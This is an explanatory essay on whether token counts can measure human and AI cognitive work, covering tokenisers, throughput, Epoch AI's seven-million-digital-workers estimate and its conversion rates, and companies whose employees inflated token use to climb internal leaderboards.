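# Tokens as a measure of human and AI cognitive work

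## What a token is and what a yardstick for work must do

A token is the unit of text that a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, reads and writes. It can be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. Companies that sell access to these models increasingly charge businesses by the token, so they keep exact counts of the tokens their systems handle.

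Forecasters, executives and commentators also use these counts to compare the number of tokens a company's models handle with the number a person reads, writes or thinks, and conclude that the company's computers equal a certain number of workers. Epoch AI, a research group, used a similar method to estimate seven million digital workers. The calculation divides the AI's token count by a conversion rate, the number of AI tokens that count as one hour or one day of human work. The result is a worker-equivalent, the number of people whose work the tokens supposedly match.

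### How text becomes tokens

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. Its makers usually build the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring strings in a large body of sample text, until the vocabulary reaches the size they want. Common words end up as one token each, while rare words stay split into several.

The saying "A fox knows many things, but a hedgehog knows one big thing." has twelve words and two punctuation marks. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran it through the tokenisers of a range of models and got 15 tokens from GPT-4's, 16 from GPT-5's and 18 from the one in Meta's first two Llama models. The tokens beyond those fourteen come from words that the tokeniser split.

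OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the usual rule of thumb as 75 words to 100 tokens. The rule can hold for a single sentence, but it does less well on wider samples. Roberts and colleagues found that the tokenisers of DeepSeek and Mistral averaged nearer 0.6 words per token over the 10,000 most common English words. For words drawn at random from the whole language, the figure fell to between 0.35 and 0.45, and *antidisestablishmentarianism* took four tokens in one vocabulary and nine in another. Essays also average about 25% more characters per token than technical papers.

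### Input, output, reasoning and cached tokens

A headline token count usually combines several kinds of token. Input tokens come from the user's question, any attached documents and the instructions the software adds. Output tokens are the ones the model generates. Many models also generate reasoning tokens before they answer. OpenAI leaves these out of the visible answer but bills them as output, so a one-line reply can be expensive. Cached tokens are input that the provider has saved from an earlier request and reuses, typically at a lower price. Google's *Understand and count tokens* has similar categories, with a separate count for tool use. Images also become tokens.

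The mix of token types matters a great deal. Ward (2026), in *Tokens*, counted the tokens that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to run the pipeline behind his blog. The total was 1.55 billion over 7,426 requests, or about 208,000 per request. At Claude Opus 5's list prices, the text the model wrote accounted for 16% of the cost. The cache accounted for the other 84%, because such an agent sends the record of its session back to the model at each step. Output tokens are the most expensive kind, so they made up less than 16% of the count.

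By the three-quarters rule, 208,000 tokens is about 156,000 words, the length of a long novel. If we treated Ward's total as reading, the agent would have read more than seven thousand novels, but it mostly reread the same notes. People do something similar when they remember, and nobody counts it.

### Throughput and serial speed

Token throughput is the number of tokens that a model, company or person handles in a given time, including all those handled in parallel. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in October 2026 that the services through which developers use its own models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or over 500 million a second, up from 7 billion a minute a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

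Serial speed is the number of tokens that one running copy of a model produces in sequence each second. Er (2026), writing for the chip maker Cerebras in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, reports up to 750 output tokens a second for one of OpenAI's models. A model's speed also depends on who hosts it. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, compared 19 services offering OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and measured speeds from 248 to 2,988 tokens a second.

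Serial speed has a ceiling because a model has to know every earlier token before it can produce the next. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated this ceiling at about 50 tokens a second for the chips of the time. A typical model needed about 200 matrix multiplications in sequence for each token, and none of them could run efficiently in much less than 100 microseconds, so each token took about 20 milliseconds. In the same 20 milliseconds, the chip could also produce a token for each of many other requests, which raised its throughput but not the speed of any one request. Cerebras's figure is fifteen times higher, so the estimate of 50 was specific to 2024 hardware, but the distinction between throughput and serial speed still holds.

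Operators raise a chip's total output by serving more requests together, but each user may then receive tokens more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* therefore advises comparing systems at the same streaming speed. Ten copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens a second, together have the same throughput as one copy writing 500, but the single copy finishes in a tenth of the time on a job where every step depends on the one before.

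### Four questions, one number

People use token counts to judge how fast AI works, how much it produces, what it can do, and what the result is worth.

At 50 tokens a second, writing the 3,000-token summary takes a minute, so serial speed measures the pace of the writing part of the job. A thousand copies running at once produce three million tokens. Neither total measures capability, such as whether the model could find the clause that lets the other party withdraw. The value of the summary depends on whether somebody needed it, so if all thousand copies summarise the same contract, 999 of the summaries have almost no value.

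*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the token as a unit of account that objectively measures task complexity and AI productivity. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that tokens differ in the resources they use and in what they contribute. A single instruction can shape an entire response, while a redundant passage takes up memory and adds little. Ward's log fits the second view much better.

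It is reasonable to want a common measure. Electricity became easy to buy, tax and plan for once everyone counted it in kilowatt-hours, and Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes hopes that tokens will do the same for AI. Economists have already used records of 380 trillion tokens to study which companies' share prices rise with AI use, which surveys and earnings calls would show later and less precisely. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) draws up a world budget of token supply and demand, modeled on a national energy budget. A measure that also covered human work would let forecasters count people and machines in the same budget.

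### Three tests for a yardstick

A token count has to pass three tests before it can support a claim about workers.

1. The same-unit test: a token must mean the same thing on both sides of the comparison.
2. The stable-rate test: the conversion rate must hold still, or at least move little, from one task, model and year to the next.
3. The tracking test: the number must rise and fall with whatever people infer from it, such as finished work, skill or economic value.

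Electricity passes the same-unit test because a kilowatt-hour from a dam is the same quantity as a kilowatt-hour from a gas plant. The obvious problem with tokens is that people do not emit them, so someone has to estimate how many their reading, writing or thinking would amount to.

An unstable rate for converting tokens into work can make estimates of AI labour unreliable. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that estimates the electricity AI labour would need, first assumed about 140 million tokens for an eight-hour workday and later revised this to about 10 million. Google's 32 billion tokens a minute come to roughly 46 trillion a day. That equals some 330,000 workers at the earlier rate and 4.6 million at the later one, though Google's computers are doing the same thing in both cases. The post also lowered the assumed price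 from about $5 to about $1 per million tokens, so its estimated cost of an AI workday fell from $700 to $10.

Token counts can also fail to track work in cruder ways. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compared versions of the same models with and without reasoning. On one benchmark, a version of xAI's Grok without reasoning produced 870,000 output tokens, while its reasoning counterpart produced 48,000. Measured by tokens, the version without reasoning did about eighteen times as much work. The most likely explanation is a malfunction, such as the model getting stuck in a loop, and the study dropped the pair from its totals.

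Gao and colleagues propose a measure that would catch such a case, the cost per correct answer:

C = p × T / A

Here p is the price per token, T is the number of tokens the model uses to reach a solution, and A is the share of its answers that are right. A rambling model costs more because its T is larger, and the cost goes to infinity as A approaches zero. The formula works because it includes A, which comes from marking the answers and can't be worked out from token counts.

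### The same-unit test among AI systems

Before anyone uses tokens to compare AI with people, a token should at least mean the same thing across AI systems. Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) checked whether it does in *Token-as-a-Utility*, for a commercial reason. China's three mobile operators already sell monthly token allowances that resemble data bundles, and an allowance that can be spent on any model needs a unit that is consistent across models.

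Researchers counted the tokens in 1,012 sentences, each available in 18 languages, under 16 tokenisers. Malay needed between 1.22 and 1.62 times as many tokens as English. Tamil needed 7.65 times as many with Meta's Llama 3 tokeniser and 1.47 times as many with Google's Gemma 3 tokeniser. A tokeniser with few vocabulary entries for Tamil script splits the text into smaller pieces. If a company switched from Llama 3 to Gemma 3 to process the same Tamil documents, its token count would fall to around a fifth, and so would a worker-equivalent computed from that count.

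Token counts differ much less for English and code. On identical English text the highest count was 1.22 times the lowest, and for every programming language the ratio was between 1.09 and 1.21. Token comparisons between models are therefore more reliable for code than for the world's languages as a whole. Anthropic and Google return a token count for text sent to Claude or Gemini but do not publish the vocabularies used to produce it, which limits what outsiders can check. *The African Language Tax* (2026) left both models out of its main comparison for that reason.

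The same number of tokens can also take very different amounts of computing. Aun and colleagues calculated how much computing one output token takes for a small Llama model on a single graphics card, using the model's published architecture and the card's memory bandwidth. On their relative scale, a token took 284.8 when the card served one request and 12.65 when it served 70 at once, a ratio of 22.5. The ratio ranged from about 10 to 48 under other plausible settings.

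The reason is that for each new token the chip must read the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, from memory. It does this once per step however many requests are waiting, so the requests share that reading. The chip must also read back what it has stored about each request's own text, and this reading is not shared. The reading per token is therefore W/n + K, where W is the shared reading, n the number of requests and K the reading for each request's own text. The two figures above imply a W of about 276 and a K of about 9, so when a request has the card to itself, almost all of the reading is of weights that 70 requests could have shared.

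This leads to a short proof that a meter cannot always match the bill if it charges each request without regard to what else the chip is doing. If a chip serves a batch of identical requests together and then serves the same requests one at a time, the meter shows the same total for both runs. The second run uses far more of the chip, so the charges cannot match the bill for both. In a simulation with five kinds of customer, calibrated on real hardware, Aun and colleagues found that plain token counting overcharged some customers relative to others by a factor of 7.36. A unit built from each model's resource needs cut this to 2.39, and recording how many requests had shared the chip cut it to 1.06.

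Computing can therefore be metered fairly well with enough care, but the amount of computing used is not a measure of the work done. A model may use 22 times as much computing to generate a token when it has no other requests to process as it does to generate the same token in a full batch, and the reader gets the same word. Aun and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of answers out of their unit and cover it in a separate part of the contract. The models they metered answered between 44% and 72% of 199 difficult exam questions correctly.

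## Epoch AI's estimate of seven million digital workers

In December 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that one company's models would eventually produce "more tokens per day than all of humanity put together", then ten times as many, then a hundred times. He was explaining to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz why OpenAI had committed $1.4 trillion to its suppliers, in an interview published as *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math* (2025).

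MBI Deep Dives' *Sam Altman's Explanation* reproduces Altman's comparison of AI and human output. He supposed that a leading AI company might generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that eight billion people might each put out 20,000, or 160 trillion in total. The company's output would be a sixteenth of humanity's. Altman called this "a really silly comparison" and thought his inputs were probably wrong, but he liked it as a rough guide to how much of the world's thinking happens in machines. He had made a similar comparison in an earlier post on X. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Generating About 100 Billion Words Per Day*, OpenAI was then generating about 100 billion words a day, a thousandth of humanity's 100 trillion.

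Altman only compared amounts of text. Earlier in 2025, Epoch AI had gone further and converted text into an equivalent number of workers. It was interested in economic growth. If a shortage of labour limits growth, and companies can double their AI chips each year while nobody can double the population, then AI that fully substitutes for workers could make the economy grow many times faster. How close the world is to that depends partly on how many workers' worth of AI a company could run today, which Epoch AI tried to estimate.

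### Nineteen trillion tokens a day

The calculation depends on how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 model handled each day. OpenAI didn't publish this number, so Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, from the company's chips and from its users' messages.

The chip estimate starts from press reports, which imply that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of the period. About 44% of them, or 480,000, were running models, and the rest were used for training and experiments. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 simple arithmetic operations a second, so 480,000 of them at full speed would do about 8 × 10^25 a day. Real systems spend much of their time waiting for data, and Epoch assumed they reach only 5% to 30% of the maximum, which gives around 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably uses between 50 billion and 300 billion of its parameters for each token, at two operations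 per parameter, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The message estimate is simpler. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. At that rate of growth, the number would have reached about 4 billion a day by September. If a message averages 4,000 tokens, that comes to 16 trillion tokens a day. Developers using OpenAI's API add perhaps 25% more, for a total of 20 trillion.

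Epoch AI combined the two and got a median of 19 trillion. The message estimate is very close to this but doesn't strongly confirm it, because its figure of 4,000 tokens per message is a guess. That is 3,000 words, far more than most ChatGPT answers, so the average only makes sense if it includes a lot of hidden reasoning or a lot of text that the model reads.

Epoch also checked its figure against Google, which reported 980 trillion tokens for a month in 2025. The article converts this to 35 trillion a day (a 31-day month makes it nearer 32 trillion) and concludes that 19 trillion is in the right area. But Google's count covers tokens processed, which very likely means input as well as output. Epoch AI's later article *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that Google's models process about eight input tokens for each output token, which would put Google's output under 4 trillion a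 day. The match therefore holds only if OpenAI's 19 trillion also includes input, and the original article describes them as tokens that GPT-5 generates. Altman's figure of 10 trillion or more is a better check, since he was speaking of output and had access to the real numbers. Using 10 trillion instead of 19 would reduce every worker count that follows by almost half.

### From tokens to seven million workers

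To convert tokens into workers, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a person gets through in a working day. It used the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, rather than the number of words people speak or write, because people think much more than they say. Over eight hours that is 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens at three quarters of a word per token. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

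The estimate of seven million treats a token of human thought as equal to a token from GPT-5, which Epoch AI concedes may not be true. So Epoch AI also looked at how many tokens GPT-5 uses on a job that takes a person an hour. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has timed human experts on software tasks and given the same tasks to AI models. On those tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour a person would have needed. At that rate, an eight-hour workday equals 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily total equals the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

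Epoch combined the thinking rate and the task rate into one distribution, with a median of 7 million workers and a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The median estimate of 7 million workers implies a conversion rate of about 2.7 million tokens a day per worker, eleven times the thinking rate. The geometric mean of the task-based range's endpoints, a suitable midpoint for such a wide range, is 7.6 million workers. The median is therefore nearly the same as the estimate the task-based rate would give alone.

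The table divides the same 19 trillion tokens by four possible rates. The lowest rate is based on an estimate of how much a person says and writes in a day, which the next part examines.

| What counts as a person's working day | Tokens | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken and written | 21,000 | 900 million |
| Thought at 380 words a minute for eight hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, low estimate | 800,000 | 24 million |
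| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, high estimate | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Every row uses the same chips, model and tokens for OpenAI, but the estimated workforce ranges from more than the European Union's population to about 2.1 million, the staff of the world's largest employer.

The headline estimate also leaves out speed, as Epoch says in a footnote. If all 2.7 million tokens in a workday were output, a copy of the model would need 15 hours to produce them at 50 tokens a second. It would need one hour at the 750 tokens a second that Cerebras reports for one OpenAI model, but the estimate would count the same amount of labour in both cases.

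### What a person's day comes to in tokens

The first two rows of the table depend on measurements of people, and there are several to choose from.

Speech is the easiest to count. Thompson (2026), who tracks the output of AI models, cites a 2007 study that found people speak about 16,000 words a day. A 2024 replication with 2,197 participants lowered this to about 13,000. Thompson adds 3,000 words for typing and other writing to the lower figure, for a total of 16,000 words, or about 21,000 tokens. Multiplying by 8.3 billion people gives 176 trillion tokens a day, close to Altman's 160 trillion.

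For a comparison with work, the count covers too much, because the 8.3 billion people include babies and the 16,000 words include gossip and other talk unrelated to work. It also leaves out all reading, listening and thinking. A radiologist can do a full day's work studying scans and dictating forty short reports, which add up to only a few thousand words.

Reading gives a higher figure. Adults read silently at about 240 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies, so eight hours of uninterrupted reading would come to about 150,000 tokens. It would be fair to compare this with the number of tokens a model reads, but it doesn't measure what the reader does with the text, such as noticing that a clause on page 40 contradicts one on page 3.

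The rate of 380 words a minute for thought is meant to account for that missing part. Using it means assuming that people think in words, that they do so at full speed for eight hours, and that all of it counts as work. Plenty of thinking isn't verbal, as when a mechanic works out where a rattle is coming from or a designer moves a shape around on a screen. Verbal thought also varies in value. At that rate, a programmer stuck on a bug for an hour would produce about 23,000 words of inner speech, of which the idea that fixed it might take up ten.

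Another approach measures information instead of words. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. For example, a fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Eight hours at 10 bits a second comes to about 77,000 tokens, which would give OpenAI 250 million digital workers. By the same method, thought at 380 words a minute would carry about 32 bits a second, three times what people express. Other estimates of the human limit go up to about 50 bits a second, so that rate of thought is not ruled out.

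The figure of 10 bits a second measures a person's output and leaves out the work of selecting it. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, and almost none of the brain's processing of that information shows up in behaviour. A chess move carries only a few bits, because there are usually a few dozen legal moves, but a grandmaster may spend half an hour choosing one.

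The four estimates for the same person on the same day are 21,000, 77,000, 150,000 and 240,000 tokens. The highest is about eleven times the lowest, so the human side of the comparison fails the same-unit test even before AI is considered. All four also measure activity, whereas an employer pays the radiologist for correct readings, which a count of words or bits doesn't measure.

Altman's prediction fares better as a claim about volume, although the answer again depends on which tokens are counted. Thompson projected in February 2026 that the output of all AI models combined would pass humanity's by June, and that a single lab's output would do so by January 2027. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited an estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter across all providers. That is about 440 trillion a day, or two and a half times Thompson's figure for humanity. However, the estimate includes the models'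 input tokens, while the human figure leaves out everything people read. By Thompson's rule of thumb of three input tokens for each output token, the models' output was about 110 trillion tokens a day, still less than humanity's.

### How agents changed the conversion rate

Epoch AI made its estimate just before agents became a large part of AI use. Agents are models that work through a job in many steps, running tools and reading the results, and they use far more tokens than chatbots do. eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* reports on the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's analysis of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. Agent-driven work used about five times as many tokens as human-driven use, and about 85% of usage involved cached input.

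Published guesses at the tokens in a human workday moved accordingly and now run from 7 million to 1.3 billion. The low end comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm whose analysts use agents to build financial models, charts and dashboards. In the firm's examples, work that would have taken a junior analyst eight hours used roughly $7 to $30 of tokens. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) puts the average price the firm pays at $0.99 per million tokens, so those jobs took about 7 to 30 million tokens. The high end comes from the forecast of AI's electricity use, which gave a range of 40 million to 1.3 billion before its author revised it.

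Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 7 million gives OpenAI 2.7 million digital workers, while dividing by 1.3 billion gives it fewer than 15,000.

Cached input explains a good part of the change. Nishball and colleagues report that their agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write, and that over 90% of the input comes from the cache. If a day of analyst work takes 15 million tokens, about the middle of the firm's range, then about 50,000 are output, roughly 1.5 million are fresh input, and 13.5 million are cached. Without the cached tokens, the total is about 1.5 million, which is within Epoch's range of 800,000 to 8 million. So for this kind of work, the number of tokens needed to replace a human day has hardly risen, and the counts look bigger because they include text the agents reread.

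The same correction doesn't close the gap at the high end, where taking 90% off 1.3 billion leaves 130 million, still sixteen times Epoch's highest rate. The remaining gap reflects a disagreement about which work to count. Building a chart from a spreadsheet has a clear end point and is easy to check, and agents do it in a few passes. The electricity forecast's author expects management, research and other work that depends on judgment to need many more tokens a day, which is why even the revised range extends to around 100 million. Nobody has good measurements of such work, partly because agents don't yet finish much of it.

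Older figures also had far more input than output tokens. caseymilkweed's *Compute as People* quotes results from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which agents and human experts each got eight hours. An average agent run cost about $123, against roughly $1,855 for a human expert, and used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens. That total is about 120 times the 240,000 tokens Epoch estimates for a day of human thought, though the output alone is about twice as many.

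A total token count gives every token the same weight, even though their prices differ widely. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, so one output token costs as much as a hundred cached ones.

Some changes in the estimate have nothing to do with work. Anthropic changed its tokeniser with Claude Opus 4.7, and Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) note in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* that the new one can produce up to 35% more tokens. Anyone who kept the old conversion rate could have seen the estimate rise from 7 million workers to almost 9.5 million without any more tasks being done. Kan and colleagues argue that buyers should look at the cost per task, since a model with a higher price per token may need fewer tokens to solve the same problem.

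The choice of model matters even more. Some of Apple's software engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper Chinese model. Measured by token count, an engineer who picks Kimi gets five times as many digital workers for the same money, though Kimi is a weaker model.

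The conversion rates look even stranger when applied to one user. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, a Stripe employee reviewed his eight weeks of using Claude Code. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, or about 2.8 million tokens per prompt and 80 million per working day. That daily total converts to 333 assistants at the thinking rate, eight at 10 million tokens per workday, and about a sixteenth of one at 1.3 billion. He could presumably judge which figure best matched his experience, but it can't be determined from the token log.

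Agents also change how many tokens the same chips can produce, which undermines the chip estimate at the start of Epoch's calculation. Long sessions slow a model down because it has more stored text to read back for each new token. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the world's newest Nvidia chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long coding session, they could generate only 500 million, a fortieth as many. If input tokens are counted too, the difference shrinks to about a factor of three. A worker count based on chips therefore needs to specify the length of the sessions and which tokens it includes. The 2025 estimate specified neither, though a footnote warned that long sessions could change the result.

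### Dividing by the brain

Before large token counts were available, forecasters calculated the number of digital workers by dividing a company's computing power by the estimated computing power of a human brain. Epoch AI runs this older method for comparison. It assumes 10^25 operations a day for OpenAI and 10^15 operations a second for a brain, gets about 100,000 workers, and describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate.

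The article's figures imply a 60- to 70-fold gap, not a 500-fold one. A day has 86,400 seconds, so 10^25 operations a day is about 1.16 × 10^20 a second. Dividing by 10^15 operations a second per brain gives about 116,000 brains. Seven million workers is 60 times that, or 70 times the rounded 100,000. A 500-fold gap would require a headline figure of about 50 million workers.

Part of the 60-fold gap comes from a mismatch in hours. The token method compares OpenAI's full day with a person's eight-hour shift, while the brain method compares it with 24 hours of brain activity. A brain does 2.9 × 10^19 operations in eight hours, so OpenAI's daily total equals what about 350,000 brains do in that time. The token estimate is 20 times that.

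The brain's computing speed is too uncertain for a factor of 20 to count as a contradiction. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible, with 10^15 near the middle. OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 12 million brains running around the clock at the low end and about 1,200 at the high end, a range that includes Epoch AI's seven million.

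The token method is better than the brain method, as long as it uses the task rate. It starts from a model that exists, and the task rate is based on jobs the model has finished. The brain method compares operations with operations, so it doesn't require an estimate of how many tokens a thought is worth. But it assumes that software turns operations into useful work as well as a brain does. That was false of the AI of ten years ago, which ran on the same arithmetic and could do almost nothing an office would pay for.

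caseymilkweed offers a third method, which goes through prices. In METR's study, about $80 of model use replaced about 13 hours of human labour, or roughly $6 an hour. That is about half the hourly cost of an H100 from Amazon's cloud, so one chip does two hours of expert work every hour. Nvidia had sold about 4 million H100s' worth of chips by the end of 2024, which makes 8 million workers if every chip ran models all the time. The post compares this with a billion knowledge workers and concludes that AI could replace about 1% of them.

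This total is close to Epoch's 7 million, but it covers all the world's Nvidia chips, while Epoch's covers 480,000. It also counts hours of work done per hour, while Epoch counts eight-hour workdays done per calendar day. In Epoch's units, caseymilkweed estimates that a chip does six workdays of work a day, and Epoch estimates about fifteen. A difference of two and a half times is small for estimates of this kind. Both methods rely on METR's tasks, though, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too.

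### Is it a lower bound?

Epoch AI says the figure of 7 million covers only tasks AI can already perform, and that AI still can't do many things people do, however much computing power it has. It doesn't claim that OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people. Epoch AI argues that the figure becomes more meaningful as AI learns more tasks, "at least as a lower bound" on AI's economic impact, because AI will also do some things that no person could.

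Restricting the estimate to tasks AI can do is sensible and answers the crudest objection, but it doesn't determine the number of workers, because those tasks need very different amounts of text. Epoch mentions that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person would need for the thinking. A professional translator might do 3,000 words in a day. A model would read about 4,000 tokens and write about 4,000 to do the same work. At 8,000 tokens a day, OpenAI would have 2.4 billion translators, many more than there is text for. The worker count differs by a factor of a thousand between translation and the more token-intensive software tasks, even though AI can do all of them.

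The task rate also depends on how METR timed people (a later section covers the method). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its human times are probably too long, because the people timed knew less about each task's background than someone who does the job every day. If a task listed at an hour takes an experienced employee half an hour, the model needs twice as many tokens per hour of real work, and the worker count falls by half. Failures also lower the count, because a model that succeeds on half its attempts spends tokens on the other half too. An employer who can't tell which attempts succeeded also has to pay somebody to check.

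A harder problem is that Epoch estimates the tokens for a workday by multiplying those for a one-hour task by eight. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that longer tasks cost more per hour. He read the costs off a METR chart of performance against spending. GPT-5 cost about $13 for each hour of human work on tasks of about 45 minutes, and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At Epoch's price of $10 per million tokens, $120 buys 12 million tokens. A workday would then take 96 million tokens, and OpenAI's 19 trillion would come to about 200,000 workers, half the lower bound of Epoch's interval.

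Ord's figures are probably too high. He notes that METR had estimated OpenAI's prices from an older, more expensive model. His method also divides the spending limit at which a model reaches a given task length by that length. A limit high enough to reach two hours has to cover some successes on much longer tasks, so the division overstates the price of a typical two-hour task. In METR's records of individual runs, GPT-5's median cost on the one-to-two-hour tasks it solved was $1.29, at the bottom of Epoch's range of $1 to $10 an hour. That median excludes unsolved tasks, and the solvable tasks at any length tend to be the cheap ones. Still, the run records support Epoch more than Ord on tokens per finished hour, at least for software tasks of up to a couple of hours. Neither source provides much evidence about eight-hour tasks, the length used in the worker count.

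The argument that 7 million is a lower bound also has a gap. AI may do things no person can, which would add to its human-equivalent work, but the total is a lower bound only if the human-equivalent estimate is solid. The 7 million figure is the middle of a distribution, and Epoch's interval allows a 5% chance that the number is below 400,000. For 7 million to be a lower bound on the impact of later AI, the tokens needed per workday would have to stay level or fall as models take on harder jobs. They might do so because models keep getting more efficient, or they might rise because the remaining jobs are long and depend on judgment. Growth in the supply of chips will probably outweigh either effect within a few years, but that argument would work just as well from a starting point of 400,000.

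Epoch estimates that GPT-5 handles 19 trillion tokens on an ordinary day, most of them in messages from ChatGPT users. OpenAI would have to stop answering nearly everyone else to put 7 million digital workers on software tasks, so that number is best read as a measure of capacity.

Epoch AI concludes that seven million digital workers, about 1% or less of the world's workforce, would be too few to cause explosive growth even if each could do everything a person does. They would matter more if they went into AI research, where the leading labs together have only about 10,000 employees. Forecasters have built scenarios around this possibility. Epoch AI also suggests that millions of copies working in parallel could share what they learn and quickly gain missing skills.

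The article's cost comparison is more useful than its headcount. A software engineer might charge $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging, and GPT-5 would do the same job for $1 to $10, using 100,000 to 1 million tokens. This comparison uses the same task rate as the headcount but doesn't require an estimate of OpenAI's chips or the speed of human thought, and a company can check it against its own bill. GPT-5 would cost as much as the engineer if a job took 5 to 10 million tokens per human hour.

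## Companies that ranked employees by token use

Epoch AI used token counts to estimate how many workers a company's computers could match. In early 2026 several technology companies used token counts on their own employees. They showed who used the most tokens, and some set targets. Employees responded by using more tokens to raise their totals, a habit that Silicon Valley called tokenmaxxing. By July the trend was fading, mostly because of its cost.

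### Leaderboards and targets

In 2025, Shopify, which makes software for online shops, seems to have built the first token leaderboard, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Microsoft had one by January 2026. Some of its most senior engineers, who had previously written little code, ranked among the top five users in the company, and vice-presidents who spent most of the day in meetings made the top 20.

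The best-known leaderboard appeared at Meta. An employee built it on their own, named it Claudeonomics after Anthropic's Claude models, and ranked the 250 heaviest users among more than 85,000 staff. These users could win titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Over 30 days the dashboard counted more than 60 trillion tokens, of which the top user accounted for 281 billion. The employee took it down in April, two days after the press wrote about it. Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, so a high count could look useful even on an unofficial list.

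Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or 2 trillion a day. At 10 million tokens per workday, one of the conversion rates from the last section, that is equivalent to 200,000 digital workers, with about 940 for the top user. The cost is just as uncertain. Gergely estimates $900 million for the month at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens. Munis prices the top user's tokens at $5 per million, which would make the total $300 million. At the $0.99 average that SemiAnalysis pays for its heavily cached agents, the total would be about $60 million.

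Other companies set spending or usage targets. An engineer at Salesforce told Gergely that a small program on employees' computers showed their spending, updated every 15 minutes, next to a minimum of $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and it also scored staff on their use of its own AI coding platform in an internal ranking called Kirorank. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

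### How employees raised their counts

An engineer at Microsoft told Gergely how they inflated their token count. They asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as looking up the answers. They also had the AI prototype features that nobody planned to build, then threw the prototypes away, and used the agent for jobs that would have been quicker by hand. The engineer was fairly new and worried about job security. They wanted to avoid looking like someone who "uses too little AI" and didn't care about reaching the top of the list.

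At Salesforce, developers asked AI for whole products unrelated to their jobs. Many also looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising, even if no one finds a new use for AI.

Amazon's staff could use a tool called MeshClaw to create agents that release code or sort email. In The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, an employee says that some colleagues used it only to maximise their token counts, and that there was "just so much pressure to use these tools". Engineers at Meta described similar waste to Gergely, and said that some outages seemed to come from careless AI-written code from people who cared more about volume than quality. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra usage anyway, because records of real coding sessions could help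 train its next model.

### The bills and the retreat

In June, Sam Altman said that OpenAI's heaviest user was consuming about 100 billion tokens a month, and that someone outside the company used even more. Six years earlier, the top user had used about 100,000 a month, a millionth as many. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* also quotes him calling cost "all of a sudden a huge issue" for customers, who had never raised it before.

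Altman's number is hard to reconcile with an earlier one. Munis reports that OpenAI's top user used 210 billion tokens in one week in March, a pace of about 900 billion a month. That week may have been unusual, or the two counts may have treated cached tokens differently.

Companies noticed the cost at about the same time. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, said her large clients' token costs were doubling almost every other month. If each developer used $200 of tokens a month, as in her example, a company with 20,000 developers would pay $4 million a month, which managers had not budgeted for. One unnamed company reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a month after failing to limit employees' use.

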